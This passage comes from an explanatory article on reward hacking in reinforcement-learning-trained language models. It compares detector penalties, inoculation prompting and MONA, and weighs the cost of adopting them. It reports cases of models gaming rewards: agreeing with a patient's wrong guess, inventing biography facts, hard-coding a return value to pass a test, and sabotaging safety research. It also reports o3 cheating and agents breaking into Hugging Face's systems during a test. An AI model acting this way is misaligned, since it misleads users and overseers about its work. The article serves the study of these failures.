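Results improved when the researchers made the detectors more sensitive, added easier problems and either used a stronger judge or discarded the answers that a probe flagged. In a medical task, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong guess, these changes cut hacking by about 23 points with a judge and 22 with a probe. Performance did not fall with the judge and fell by 1.2 points with the probe. In a task of writing short biographies, where the model invented facts to appear more detailed, the judge cut hacking by 86 points but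 the probe by only 9. Wong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

A penalty seems to do little harm to performance when the environment has no loopholes. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models trained with several such safeguards in that kind of environment scored about the same on three standard programming tests as models trained normally. But those tests consist of ordinary problems, so they don't measure how often a detector would flag a valid solution because it looked strange, which is how a penalty would suppress the programming equivalent of move 37.

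### Changing what the model learns from a hack

With inoculation prompting, developers leave the faulty reward in place and change the instructions. During training, they tell the model in the prompt that hacking is acceptable, or even ask for it. They remove that instruction afterwards, hoping the model has learned to hack only when asked.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this with supervised training in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained a model on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value, and added an instruction to the prompts to write code that works only on that test. When evaluated without the instruction, the model hacked less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions with a neutral prompt. Even though every training example was a hack, training with two of the four prompts made the model better at programming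 than it had been before, probably because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

The prompt's wording matters a great deal. When Wichers and colleagues used the method against flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction removed much of its effect. They found that the prompts that made the untrained model misbehave most were usually the best to train with. On data without hacks, inoculation did not significantly harm performance on the trained tasks, though in one case the model became worse at following instructions.

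In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic used inoculation in RL for a different purpose. Models that learn to hack programming tasks can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as by sabotaging safety research, and the researchers wanted to prevent this. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the inoculated models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned.

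Jose and Stastny reproduced this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to describe hacking favourably, but after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. They cite another replication in which inoculation prompts had no measurable benefit.

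The table separates three effects that people easily confuse.

| Study | Hacking once the prompt is gone | Honest performance | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wichers and colleagues, supervised training | Lower | Higher than without the prompt | Not the aim |
| Anthropic, November 2025, RL | Not investigated | Not investigated | Prevented |
| Jose and Stastny, RL | Not the aim | None reported | Prevented |
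| *Steering RL Training*, RL | From low to almost complete, depending on the run | Lowest with the most protective prompt | Not investigated |
| *Countdown-Code*, RL | Nearly eliminated | Lower than with penalties or filtered data | Not the aim |

The good results for honest performance come from supervised training, where the model doesn't choose its own examples. In RL, a prompt that encourages hacking also changes what the model tries. If the model uses its attempts to exploit the loophole, it gets less practice at the real task.

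### How close is current practice to MONA?

Training a chatbot on human ratings of single answers already resembles MONA, as Lindner remarked to Filan. Each answer is one step, and the rater scores it without waiting to see what the user does with it. The resemblance ends when a model works through dozens of steps and training rewards every step based on the final result.

In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader asked why companies hadn't already adopted MONA for agents that use computers, if it works. One of the researchers, who works for such a company, declined to speculate. But he didn't think any leading laboratory was so efficient that he couldn't suggest improvements, so the lack of adoption needn't mean that companies had tried MONA and rejected it.

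To apply it, he would have the evaluator judge perhaps a hundred actions at a time instead of approving every click. He would also show the evaluator the immediate result of each step, but nothing later, because this seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

Developers have little evidence of how much performance they would lose by using MONA. Another commenter asked for tests on tasks not chosen for their loopholes, to see whether MONA could compete with ordinary RL. The team had tried more realistic tasks at the start of the project but had trouble getting any kind of RL to work over several steps. The researcher thought this would be easier by the time of the comment, but most of the team had moved on to other work.

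### Who should pay, and when?

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. The researcher who answered the commenters said there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time, let alone hacking over several steps, so a developer would probably be giving up performance without any benefit. The team believes the loss of performance is justified for strongly superhuman systems, whose plans people couldn't judge. MONA is meant for cases where developers don't trust the reward and don't expect maximising it to produce the agent they want.

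Competition makes it harder for companies to adopt MONA. An agent trained with MONA will look worse on the evaluation that supplied its reward, and the benefit appears only on a ground-truth score, which the company may not have. If only one company adopted MONA, its product would therefore seem inferior. Farquhar hopes that a coalition might agree on systems that are good enough instead of as powerful as possible, provided people could still get what they want from AI, but he calls this a gamble.

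Some developers may expect repairs and better detection to be enough. The post on frontier models that reported o3's cheating supports this expectation by noting that companies already have a strong incentive to fix reward hacking, because it makes their products less useful and slows further RL. But the incentive is strongest for hacks that customers notice. The post's author worries that some researchers will train away visible hacks without checking whether less visible ones remain, and calls MONA a promising step towards rewards that are harder to hack.

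In every experiment on penalties, filtering and inoculation, the researchers knew the loophole in advance, so the results don't settle this disagreement. They show that developers can often suppress a known hack with modest downsides. MONA is designed for hacks that nobody has identified, where developers wouldn't know what a detector should look for.

Events have weakened the premise that serious reward hacking is rare. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their computer-hacking skills. Wong and colleagues note that people have suggested unchecked reward hacking as one explanation. The advice against using MONA predates the break-in. Still, people could tell that the break-in was wrong once they discovered it, so it supports closer supervision of long tasks more directly than it supports giving up strategies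 that nobody understands.

To decide whether to use MONA, a developer would need to know roughly how much performance it loses, how often it prevents a hack, and how much damage the hack would do. Suppose an agent's work on a task is worth 100 with ordinary RL and 80 with MONA, and that MONA prevents a hack that would otherwise occur once in 100 tasks. The trade is worth making if the hack would do more than 2,000 in damage. A hack by a coding assistant whose changes people review and can undo will rarely do that much damage, but a hack by an agent that runs a hospital's drug orders for months could easily do more. The 80 and the one in 100 are both invented, and no developer has published either number for a real agent.
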